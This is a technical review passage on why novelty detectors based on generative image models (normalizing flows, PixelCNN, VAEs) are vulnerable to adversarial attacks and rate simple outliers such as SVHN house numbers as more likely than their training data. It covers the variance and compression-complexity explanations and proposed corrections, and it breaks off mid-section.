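# Adversarial vulnerability of novelty detectors built on generative models

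## What are these detectors, and why were they expected to resist attack?

Novelty detectors recognise outliers, or out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from a machine-learning system's training data. Many use a generative model, which models how the training data are distributed. The detector rejects an input if the model assigns it a low probability or cannot reproduce it well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, lists many uses of such detectors in the run-time monitoring of autonomous machines.

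Novelty detectors are needed because an ordinary image classifier assigns probabilities to a fixed list of classes even when the image belongs to none of them. The classifier ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the classes are ten kinds of animals and vehicles, a photograph of a house number still gets a probability for each, and the highest of these can be high. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier result in which rotating a handwritten digit was enough to make a network predict a different digit with high confidence.

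In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) observed that companies hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and identified novel inputs as an important source of error. Bishop studied how the reliability of a network's outputs depends on the novelty of its inputs, and tested a numerical measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Later researchers took from this work the proposal to fit a density model $p(x)$ to the training inputs and refuse to classify any $x$ whose density is too low. The classifier had few training examples in low-density regions, so its answers there deserve little trust. The method also needs no examples of outliers, which is useful because nobody can collect examples of every input that might occur.

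### How each kind of model scores an input

The density model is the hard part for images, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers and the model has to assign a density to every possible combination of them.

A normalizing flow does this with an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a code $z=f(x)$ of the same size. Training pushes the codes of normal images towards a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood then follows from the change-of-variables rule:

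$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term measures how probable the code is. The second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches space around $x$, since a region that $f$ has to spread out must have been densely packed. With a single variable of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the right map is $f(x)=(x-\mu)/\sigma$ and the volume term is $-\log\sigma$, so tightly clustered data get a higher density. For images, calculating the determinant would in general take a great deal of computation. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio avoided this in *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016) by using layers that copy one part of the input unchanged and use it to compute a scale and a shift for the rest. The determinant of such a layer is the product of the scales. Their model, RealNVP, and its successor Glow are the flows that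 researchers have attacked most often.

An autoregressive model gets an exact likelihood without any code. It goes through the image row by row and predicts each value from those before it:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, treated every colour value as a choice among 256 levels, with green predicted after red and blue after green. Their fastest version, PixelCNN, uses masked convolutions so that no prediction depends on pixels still to come.

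The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, has an encoder that maps an image to a distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over hidden codes, and a decoder that maps a code back to a distribution $p(x\mid z)$ over images. The exact likelihood would require a sum over all possible codes, which is out of reach, so training maximises a lower bound on it, the ELBO:

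$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first part of the ELBO is a reconstruction term. The second is a code term, which penalizes codes that stray from the prior $p(z)$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. As Kingma and Welling explain in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), the bound falls short of the true log-likelihood by exactly the encoder's error, the divergence between $q(z\mid x)$ and the correct distribution over codes. In novelty detection, a low ELBO can therefore mean that an image is improbable, or only that the encoder handles it badly. A suitably weighted average over many sampled codes gives a closer estimate of the log-likelihood.

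A plain autoencoder drops the probabilities altogether. An encoder $e$ compresses the input, a decoder $g$ expands it again, and the novelty score is the reconstruction error

$$\|x-g(e(x))\|^2$$

A network with a narrow code should have the capacity to learn only the regularities of its training data, so it should reproduce anything else badly. The idea is still in use. *Infer3D* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs three-dimensional objects from images and treats the error of its first attempt as a sign that the object is unfamiliar.

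Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training mixes an image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ at a randomly chosen level $k$, giving $x_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_k$ shrinks as the noise grows. A network $\hat\epsilon$ then has to guess the noise, and its average error can serve as a novelty score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{k,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_k,k)\|^2$$

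*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) shows that this error is a reweighted form of a variational bound like the VAE's, with less weight on the lowest noise levels. The error is therefore related to the likelihood but not equal to it. A detector can instead have the model restore the noisy image and measure how far the result is from the original.

A generative classifier, finally, models the inputs of each class separately and picks a label with Bayes' rule:

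$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built generative classifiers from VAE-like models and named them deep Bayes. Bayes' rule divides the joint density of the input and each class by the input's total density $p(x)$, and this division hides novelty. If two classes are equally common and an image has a log-likelihood of −9,000 under the first and −9,010 under the second, the first class gets a probability above 99.99%, even if normal images score around −5,000 and this one is very unlikely under both. The detector therefore has to use the densities before the division. Li and colleagues rejected an input when $p(x)$ was too low, or when its joint density with the predicted label was unusually low for that class.

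### From a score to a decision

Most of the experiments use a few small image collections:

- MNIST: greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes.
- FashionMNIST: greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, meant as a harder replacement.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes.
- SVHN: colour photographs of house numbers, also 32 by 32 pixels.
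- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces, which researchers crop and shrink as needed.

Likelihoods of whole images are unwieldy numbers, so researchers usually report bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of input values. Lower means more likely. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 levels of each value would score exactly 8. Van den Oord and colleagues reported that PixelCNN reached 3.14 on CIFAR-10 test images, which means that a compression scheme based on the model would use an average of 3.14 bits for each colour value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, so the whole image would take about 9,650 bits. Even a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension adds up to 307 bits per image, which changes the likelihood by a factor of about $10^{92}$.

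To set a threshold, one scores a batch of normal inputs and decides how many false alarms to tolerate. Li and colleagues give one formula, the mean of the normal scores plus a multiple of their standard deviation, but in their tests they chose the threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of clean training data. A third method ranks the new input against the training data. If 499 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are at least as improbable as a new image, the new image gets a p-value of 500/50,001, about 0.01. None of these methods uses outliers, but some detectors do use a few. The threshold for *Infer3D* was based on five familiar and five unfamiliar objects, so it depends on which unfamiliar objects were chosen.

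The usual measure of quality is the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random outlier as more novel than a random normal input. Suppose three normal images score 3.1, 3.4 and 3.6 bits per dimension and three outliers score 3.3, 3.9 and 4.2. The outlier at 3.3 scores higher than only one normal image, and the other two outliers score higher than all three, so the AUROC is 7 out of 9 pairs, or 78%. Chance would give 50%, and 0% would mean that every outlier looked more normal than every normal image. A threshold at the normal mean plus two standard deviations, about 3.78, would catch two outliers and miss the third. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still miss the inputs somebody cares about.

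### The case for expecting robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed that such inputs lie mostly in regions where the training distribution has low probability, even when they look ordinary. One of their reasons was that an image crafted against one classifier often fools others, which suggests that the image itself is unusual. If all the classifiers lacked training examples in the same region, they would all fail there.

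Song and colleagues tested the idea by training a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. They then altered test images with four attacks on a separate classifier and, for comparison, with random noise, changing no colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255. The attacks systematically lowered the images' likelihoods under the PixelCNN, although it had no information about the attacks or the classifier. Ranking each image's likelihood against those of the training images helped to distinguish altered images from clean ones, most clearly for the attacks that made larger changes. They also used the model to repair inputs by replacing each with a more probable image nearby before classification, which raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 32% to 70%.

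The random noise also lowered the likelihood but harmed the classifier much less. Low density therefore cannot fully explain why adversarial examples work, even if it is a good way to detect them.

Researchers often put the same argument in geometric terms. Natural images fill only a thin, curved surface (a manifold) in the space of all possible pixel values, and almost every direction leads off it. An attack that exploits a classifier's weaknesses is not constrained to stay on the surface, so a good model of the surface should detect the altered image. Li and colleagues call this the "off-manifold" conjecture and argue that it favours generative classifiers in particular. If a separate network does the classifying, an attacker may find an image that the density model rates as normal but the classifier still gets wrong. A generative classifier uses the same model to classify images and to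 detect abnormal ones. To pass as a dog, an altered image of a cat must have a high density under the dog model, and if that model is accurate, the image has to look like a dog.

I find it useful to separate what this argument needs from what the experiments supplied.

The argument depends on a density model that is accurate both near the training data and away from it. Nalisnick and colleagues cast doubt on this when they found that unrelated images can score higher than the training data. The argument also requires every successful attack to leave the manifold, but the evidence covers only the attacks that people happened to run. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) gives a counterexample using artificial data that lie on spheres. An attack that keeps each point on its own sphere, so that its true class cannot change, still finds errors. Most importantly, the altered images in the PixelCNN test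 came from attacks on the classifier, with no attempt to keep their likelihood high. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) notes that defences built on the off-manifold idea, including PixelDefend, have a poor record.

### What an attacker can want, know and change

*Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of attack on a likelihood score. An in-distribution attack alters a normal input until the detector rejects it, causing a false alarm, while an out-of-distribution attack alters an outlier until the detector accepts it. If the detector guards a classifier, an attacker may also want to alter a normal image so that the classifier mislabels it but the detector still accepts it.

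A linear flow, the simplest kind, shows why small changes can matter so much. Its density is a Gaussian, and Pope and colleagues worked out the best in-distribution attack on it exactly. Starting from the mean, a change of length $\varepsilon$ lowers the log-likelihood most along the direction in which the data vary least. The drop is $\varepsilon^2/(2\lambda_{\min})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance in that direction. A change of length 1 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5 if the variance is 1, and by 50 if it is 0.01. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually almost equal, so images have many directions of very low variance, and faint pixel noise moves an image along them.

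Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. One with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, or craft inputs on a substitute model and hope that they transfer. A test can give the attacker white-box access to one component and no knowledge of another. In the main experiments of Li and colleagues, for example, the attacker could differentiate through the classifier but did not know that a detector existed. An adaptive attack is designed against the whole defence, including the detection step, and only tests that use such attacks provide much evidence about security.

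Most studies limit how much an attack can alter an image, typically by capping the change to any single pixel. The cap keeps the content of a normal image the same, but it makes less sense for an outlier. Someone who wants to get a forbidden object past a detector has to preserve the object but may be free to repaint everything around it, so some attacks set no limit.

The standard tool for attacks of limited size is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It repeats three steps:

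1. Compute the gradient of a chosen score $s$ with respect to the input, which shows how each pixel should change to raise the score.
2. Move every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set $S$, for instance by clipping any pixel that has moved too far from its original value.

In one line,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x s(x^t))\big)$$

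In an attack on a classifier, $s$ is the classification loss. To attack a likelihood detector, the attacker only has to replace $s$ with $\log p(x)$ to get an outlier accepted, or with $-\log p(x)$ to get a normal input rejected. Detectors that use reconstruction or denoising errors can be attacked in the same way, although the attacker may have to average gradients over several draws if the score involves random sampling.

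Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the best that any gradient-based attack can do, but acknowledged that isolated inputs with much higher loss might exist. So although a successful PGD attack proves that a detector is vulnerable, a failed one shows only that PGD found nothing with the score and limit used.

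## Do generative models rate unrelated images as more likely than their training data?

An attacker only has to alter an outlier if the detector would otherwise reject it. Nalisnick and colleagues found that likelihood detectors accept some outliers as they are. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, in a version small enough to fit on one GPU, and calculated likelihoods for the test images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The model had only ever seen animals and vehicles, so house numbers should have come out as less likely. They came out as far more likely, and so did MNIST digits under a Glow trained on FashionMNIST clothing. In average bits per dimension, where lower means more likely:

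| Glow trained on | Its training images | Its test images | Unrelated test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

Each colour image has 3,072 values, so 3.464 bits per dimension comes to about 10,641 bits per image and 2.389 to about 7,339. The gap of 3,302 bits is a likelihood ratio of roughly $10^{994}$. Histograms showed the entire SVHN test set shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few odd images did not cause the gap.

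A Glow model trained on SVHN scored 2.057 bits per value on SVHN test images, only a third of a bit better than the model trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN's house numbers seem to be easy to predict, even for a model that wasn't trained on them.

The other pairs showed the same pattern. Glow trained on CelebA faces rated SVHN as more likely than faces. Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, rated SVHN much higher than ImageNet, and rated CIFAR-10 and its 100-class sibling CIFAR-100 slightly higher. RealNVP behaved like Glow, as did a PixelCNN and a VAE, which Nalisnick and colleagues tested on the two pairs in the table. These models calculate likelihood in very different ways, so properties specific to invertible networks cannot fully explain the results.

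The failure does not occur when the training and test datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, and one trained on MNIST correctly gives FashionMNIST images a lower likelihood than handwritten digits. A detector tested only in this direction would appear to work very well.

Nalisnick and colleagues also scored two kinds of artificial image. The CIFAR-10 model gave a plain grey image, with every value at 128, 0.589 bits per dimension. That is about 1,800 bits in total, less than a fifth of the figure for a real test photograph. Random images got 15.773 bits per dimension, much worse than the 8 bits that come from treating all pixel values as equally likely. The detector therefore rejects random images but rates a plain grey one as more normal than any of the photographic test sets.

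### Ruling out the obvious causes

To find the cause, Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the two parts of Glow's log-likelihood, the code density and the volume term, separately. The codes of house numbers were slightly less probable than those of CIFAR-10 images, as they should be. But the volume term was much higher for house numbers, which more than offset their lower code density.

The volume term therefore seemed the likely cause. Training favours flows that make this term large, and it is large when the code is sensitive to small changes in the image. Older methods of regularising neural networks penalised this sensitivity.

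To test the suspicion, they built a constant-volume Glow, whose volume term is the same for every image and so cannot affect the ranking. Its coupling layers shift values without scaling them, and its remaining convolutions stretch space by a fixed amount. SVHN still scored higher than CIFAR-10, so removing the volume term's influence doesn't fix the problem, even though the term accounts for the result in ordinary Glow.

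Two further checks dealt with the training process. If the model had learned the right ranking at first and lost it through overfitting, stopping early would have helped. But the curves for SVHN and CIFAR-10 never crossed during training. An accident of one training run might also have been to blame, so Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glows from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods. The histogram looked almost the same as before. (Scores that subtract the disagreement among several models are a separate proposal.)

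### The variance argument

Suppose a model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 that fits its training data exactly, and the outliers also have mean 0 but a variance of 0.25. The outliers lie closer to the peak on average, so their average log-density is higher by $(1-0.25)/2=0.375$. With 3,072 independent values of this kind, the difference is 1,152. Nalisnick and colleagues argue that something similar happens with images of house numbers.

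Call the training distribution $p^*$ and the outlier distribution $q$. Outliers get the higher average log-likelihood if the following difference is positive:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]$$

Close to some point $x_0$, the log-likelihood is roughly a constant plus a slope term plus a curvature term:

$$\log p(x)\approx\log p(x_0)+g^\top(x-x_0)+\tfrac12(x-x_0)^\top H(x-x_0)$$

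Here $g$ is the gradient at $x_0$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Average this over each distribution and subtract. The constant cancels. If both distributions have the mean $x_0$, the slope terms average to zero as well, which leaves only the curvature and the two covariance matrices:

$$\Delta\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\{H(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

In a constant-volume flow the volume term has no curvature, so $H$ comes entirely from the density of the code. For Gaussian codes with variance $\sigma_z^2$, the log of that density is $-\|f(x)\|^2/(2\sigma_z^2)$ plus a constant. Nalisnick and colleagues treat $f$ as multiplying each colour channel $c$ by a fixed factor $\alpha_c$, which depends on the convolution weights. The curvature for a pixel in that channel is then $-\alpha_c^2/\sigma_z^2$. If one also ignores correlations between pixels, the result is

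$$\Delta\approx\frac{1}{2\sigma_z^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\,(V^{*}_c-V^{q}_c)$$

where $V_c$ is the variance of channel $c$ summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the three channels these sums are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. Inserting them gives

$$\Delta\approx\frac{1}{2\sigma_z^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

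Squares cannot be negative, so SVHN gets the higher likelihood whatever the weights are. That would explain why neither further training nor averaging five models made any difference. It also fits the asymmetry, because swapping the two datasets reverses the sign. The ImageNet results fit too, since ImageNet has the highest variance and the lowest likelihood, and SVHN has the lowest variance and the highest likelihood.

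If the argument is right, moving every pixel towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood, because it reduces the variance. Nalisnick and colleagues greyed images from both CIFAR-10 and SVHN in this way, and the likelihoods of both rose. Greying an image completely produces the blank image that scored 0.589. Greying needs no gradients or access to the model, so someone trying to get an outlier past the detector could do it with any photo editor.

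Noise has the opposite effect. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added Gaussian noise to SVHN images before scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. Once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, or two to three levels out of 255, the AUROC approached 100%. Noise that a person would barely see can therefore change how the models rank house numbers against photographs.

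### How far the argument reaches

Some of the derivation's assumptions are rough. The average SVHN and CIFAR-10 images are similar, but their individual values differ by up to nearly 38 levels out of 255, and any difference in means brings the slope term back. The expansion, which Nalisnick and colleagues call a crude approximation, is accurate only near $x_0$, while real photographs lie far from the average image. Treating $f$ as a fixed scaling of each channel is also a simplification, because the shifts in a constant-volume flow depend on other pixels. The formula doesn't cover ordinary Glow, PixelCNN or VAEs, which all fail in the same way.

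The formula's most serious problem may be that it ignores correlations between pixels. Uniform random noise has a variance of 1/12 per value, which adds up to about 85 per channel. If the three factors $\alpha_c$ are similar, the formula implies that the likelihood of noise is below that of CIFAR-10 by about twice as much as the likelihood of SVHN is above it. In ordinary Glow, random images were 12.3 bits per dimension worse than CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN was 1.1 bits better, a ratio of more than eleven. The comparison is loose because it applies the formula to a model with a varying volume term and assumes that the random images were uniform noise. But the large gap between the two ratios suggests that the likelihood depends on more than the variance of single pixels.

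An exact identity, which Kim and Yoon take from earlier work, avoids the expansion and applies to any model with a density:

$$\Delta=\big[\mathbb{H}(p^*)-\mathbb{H}(q)\big]+\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\big]$$

$\mathbb{H}$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and the KL terms measure how badly the model fits each distribution. Training makes $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)$ small, so outliers score higher on average if their entropy is lower than that of the training data by more than $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, the model's misfit to them. The analysis now includes correlations between pixels. However, nobody can calculate $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ for outliers that haven't turned up yet, so the identity is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

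### Does the choice of prior matter?

The calculation also assumes that the codes form a single cloud, because the prior over codes is normally one standard Gaussian. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argued that this choice contributes to the failure. Clothing pictures fall into separate clusters, such as trousers and shoes. A flow is a continuous, invertible map, so it can stretch and bend the cloud but cannot split it. Some density must therefore remain between the clusters, where there are no training images.

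They demonstrated this with artificial two-dimensional data. The normal points formed two clusters centred at −3.5 and 3.5 on the horizontal axis, and the outliers were tightly grouped at the origin. A small flow with a standard Gaussian prior gave the normal points an average log-likelihood of −3.25 and the outliers −4.87, which is uncomfortably close. With a prior made of two Gaussians, the outliers' log-likelihood dropped to −40.11.

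The true log-density around the origin is about −13.6. The first model overestimated the density there by a factor of several thousand, and the second underestimated it by much more. The second is the better detector even though its estimate in this gap is less accurate. When Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the test in ten dimensions, the outliers scored much higher than the normal points under the single Gaussian, while the two-part prior again gave the outliers far lower likelihoods.

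For images, they fixed the components of the prior in advance and assigned each training image to one of them, using its label or a clustering algorithm. They first trained on just two FashionMNIST classes, trousers and sneakers, and measured the negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits, where higher means less likely:

| Training images and prior | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|
| Trousers and sneakers, one Gaussian | 1,648 | 1,372 |
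| Trousers only, one Gaussian | 1,977 | 1,792 |
| Sneakers only, one Gaussian | 1,578 | 1,595 |
| Trousers and sneakers, two Gaussians | 2,822 | 2,680 |

With two Gaussians, both models assigned MNIST lower likelihood than the clothing images. The middle rows are a test of whether the improvement came simply from giving each component an easier set of images to fit. Training on one class with one Gaussian had a much smaller effect, so most of the improvement must have come from separating the classes in code space.

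Moving the components further apart lowered the likelihood of MNIST and left that of the clothing test images almost unchanged. In the Glow test the centres were at −50 and 50 along a single code coordinate, with unit variance. A code halfway between them has a log-density $50^2/2=1{,}250$ lower than one at a centre, and the likelihood of MNIST fell by about 1,308. One coordinate out of 784 could therefore account for nearly all of the improvement. This matters if the method is used for security, and Kamoi and Kobayashi did not test it against an attacker.

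The method also worked less well on more varied data. With four clothing classes, it reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On CIFAR-10, even a single class was too varied, so Kamoi and Kobayashi split two classes into four clusters each and kept only one cluster from each class. This lowered SVHN's likelihood, but the effect was limited for Glow. They concluded that the approach is hard to use unless the data consist of tight, well-separated clusters. The prior clearly influences which outliers get high likelihoods, but changing it has not solved the problem in general.

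### Do newer models still fail?

Most of the work so far dates from 2018 and 2019, and flows have changed since then. Kim and Yoon tested Residual Flow, which builds an invertible network without coupling layers, alongside Glow. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tested a continuous flow, in which a network specifies a velocity at every point and an image drifts gradually into Gaussian noise. They trained it by flow matching, a recent method that teaches the network to predict the direction from noise to data. The AUROC of the plain likelihood was as follows, with Kim and Yoon's results in the first two columns of figures:

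| Training data | Outliers | Glow | Residual Flow | Continuous flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 8.1% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 12.9% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 51.4% | 63.5% | 49.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 74.1% | 58.2% | 72.8% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.2% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 73.6% | 88.0% | not tested |

The SVHN failure has not become less severe. When Bomatter and colleagues pooled the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets, the 150 images with the lowest likelihoods under the CIFAR-10 model all came from CIFAR-10. A detector with a threshold set to reject only the least likely images would have rejected normal ones.

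The MNIST result seems less reliable. In Kim and Yoon's tests, both flows ranked most digits as more novel than clothing, the reverse of the 2018 finding. They had enlarged the images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied the grey channel three times, which may explain the difference, but they did not investigate it.

Bomatter and colleagues also scored CIFAR-10 images damaged in 19 standard ways. Four kinds of noise gave an AUROC of about 100%. Reduced contrast gave 19% and Gaussian blur 20%, so the detector usually rated these images as more normal than intact ones. The contrast result repeats the greying test on a model developed after 2018.

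Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that continuous flows for speech synthesis also give outliers high likelihoods. *Why the Counterintuitive Phenomenon of Likelihood* (2026) reports that the reversal rarely appears when generative models are used to detect anomalies in tabular data. A likelihood detector that fails on photographs may therefore still work on tabular data such as sensor readings.

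It is still unclear whether the strongest recent flows rate unrelated images as more likely than their training data. *Normalizing Flows Are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai et al., 2025) introduced TarFlow, which beat the previous best likelihoods on images by a large margin, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on outliers. Higher likelihoods for normal images don't show that the problem is gone, because Glow's fit to CIFAR-10 also improved during training while the gap in likelihood between CIFAR-10 and SVHN stayed roughly the same.

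## Why do simple images get high likelihood?

The variance argument treats every pixel separately, so it leaves out how well a pixel's neighbours predict it. Thinking of likelihood as compression accounts for this. As Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) explain in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, arithmetic coding can use a probability model to store any image in a file whose length is within two bits of $-\log_2 p(x)$. An image with a high likelihood therefore fits in a small file.

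Any model that has learned to predict pixels from their neighbours gives smooth images high likelihood, and so needs few bits to store them, whatever they show. Suppose the neighbours of a pixel in the middle of a plain wall are all at level 120, and the model gives that level a probability of 0.9. Storing the value then takes $-\log_2 0.9\approx0.15$ bits, whether the wall is behind a truck or a house number. In a patch of fur, the neighbours may only narrow the value down to about 32 equally likely levels, so storing it takes 5 bits.

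Noise lowers an image's likelihood because it is unpredictable. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, added noise to SVHN images that raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Under Glow, the noisy images had lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10, although by the variance argument SVHN should have kept its advantage. The rise in variance corresponds to noise of about 1.6 levels out of 255, and Gaussian noise of that size takes about 2.7 bits per value to store, however good the model is. In the tests by Nalisnick and colleagues, clean SVHN images took less than 2.4 bits per value in total.

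Training does little to prevent simple images from getting high likelihood. A density must integrate to one, so it cannot be high everywhere, but it can be high on structured images because they fill only a tiny part of pixel space. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) proved that for any bounded density and any finite set of outliers, there is another density that agrees with the first on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the outliers. The training objective has the same value for both, so the density away from the training images depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

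### Measuring complexity by file size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, measured an image's complexity by compressing it without loss:

$$L(x)=\frac{|C(x)|}{d}$$

Here $|C(x)|$ is the length of the compressed image in bits and $d$ is the number of values. They tried PNG, JPEG2000 and the newer FLIF, none of which learns from the detector's training data.

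They then trained Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10 and scored images from 12 data sets. Images of a single colour had the highest average likelihood, followed by handwritten characters, digits, clothing and house numbers. Photographs scored lower, and random noise scored lowest. Across the data sets, the correlation between $L$ and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and compressor. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was between −0.75 and −0.78. On SVHN, using PNG file size alone as the novelty score gave an AUROC of 7.7%, and using either model's likelihood gave 8.3%.

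Correlation doesn't show that complexity is the cause, so Serrà and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They averaged random images over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels and enlarged the results to the original size. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew. But averaging over 2-by-2 blocks also cuts the variance of random noise to a quarter, so this test cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of variance. The faint-noise test by Lu and colleagues separates them better because it hardly changed the variance.

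If complexity distorts the likelihood, one can try to subtract it. The score is

$$S(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d}-L(x)$$

and a higher $S$ means a more novel image. One can think of the compressor as a general-purpose model that gives every image the probability $2^{-|C(x)|}$. $S$ then measures how much worse the trained model does than this general one, in bits per value.

Average figures from Zhang and colleagues show how it works. Their PixelCNN, trained on CIFAR-10, needed 3.12 bits per value for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.13 for SVHN. FLIF needed 4.19 and 2.93. The scores are

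$$3.12-4.19=-1.07\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2.13-2.93=-0.80$$

House numbers now score as more novel than CIFAR-10 photographs, by 0.27 bits per value or about 830 bits per image. For CelebA faces, though, the same calculation gives $3.33-4.44=-1.11$, so the average face scores as slightly less novel than the average CIFAR-10 photograph. Serrà and colleagues suggest, as one option, rejecting images with $S$ above zero, but all three averages are negative, so that rule would accept them.

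With FLIF as the compressor, Serrà and colleagues reported these AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Outliers | Glow, likelihood | Glow, $S$ | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 2.4% | 100% | 0.6% | 100% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| CelebA | 62.1% | 86.3% | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
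| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |

The correction works very well on simple outliers and much less well on photographs as complex as the training data. Its performance also depends on the compressor. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000.

Later tests were less favourable. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, learned from Serrà and colleagues that the published figures compare outliers with the model's training images, which can make detection look easier than it is. In their own version, which used PNG and unseen normal images, Glow reached 75.4% on SVHN and 57.3% on CIFAR-100. The correction also made detection worse where the plain likelihood had worked, lowering the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from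 98.3% to 74.4% for a Glow trained on SVHN.

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, got an even worse result for that pair, 8.1%, using JPEG2000. Complex photographs have long files, and subtracting a large $L$ can make them look normal. When trained on CIFAR-10, their version of the score detected SVHN (94.1%) but not CelebA (52.8%) or TinyImageNet (36.0%). They proposed keeping file size and code density as two separate numbers and learning which combinations are normal. With Residual Flow, this method scored at least 91.9% on all twelve sets of outliers when trained on CIFAR-10, but below 60% on photographs of towers when trained on SVHN.

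### How a flow predicts hidden pixels

File size shows which images get high likelihoods, but not how a flow comes to favour them. Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the coupling layers of RealNVP and Glow, which copy one part of the image, $x_{\text{id}}$, and use it to scale and shift the rest:

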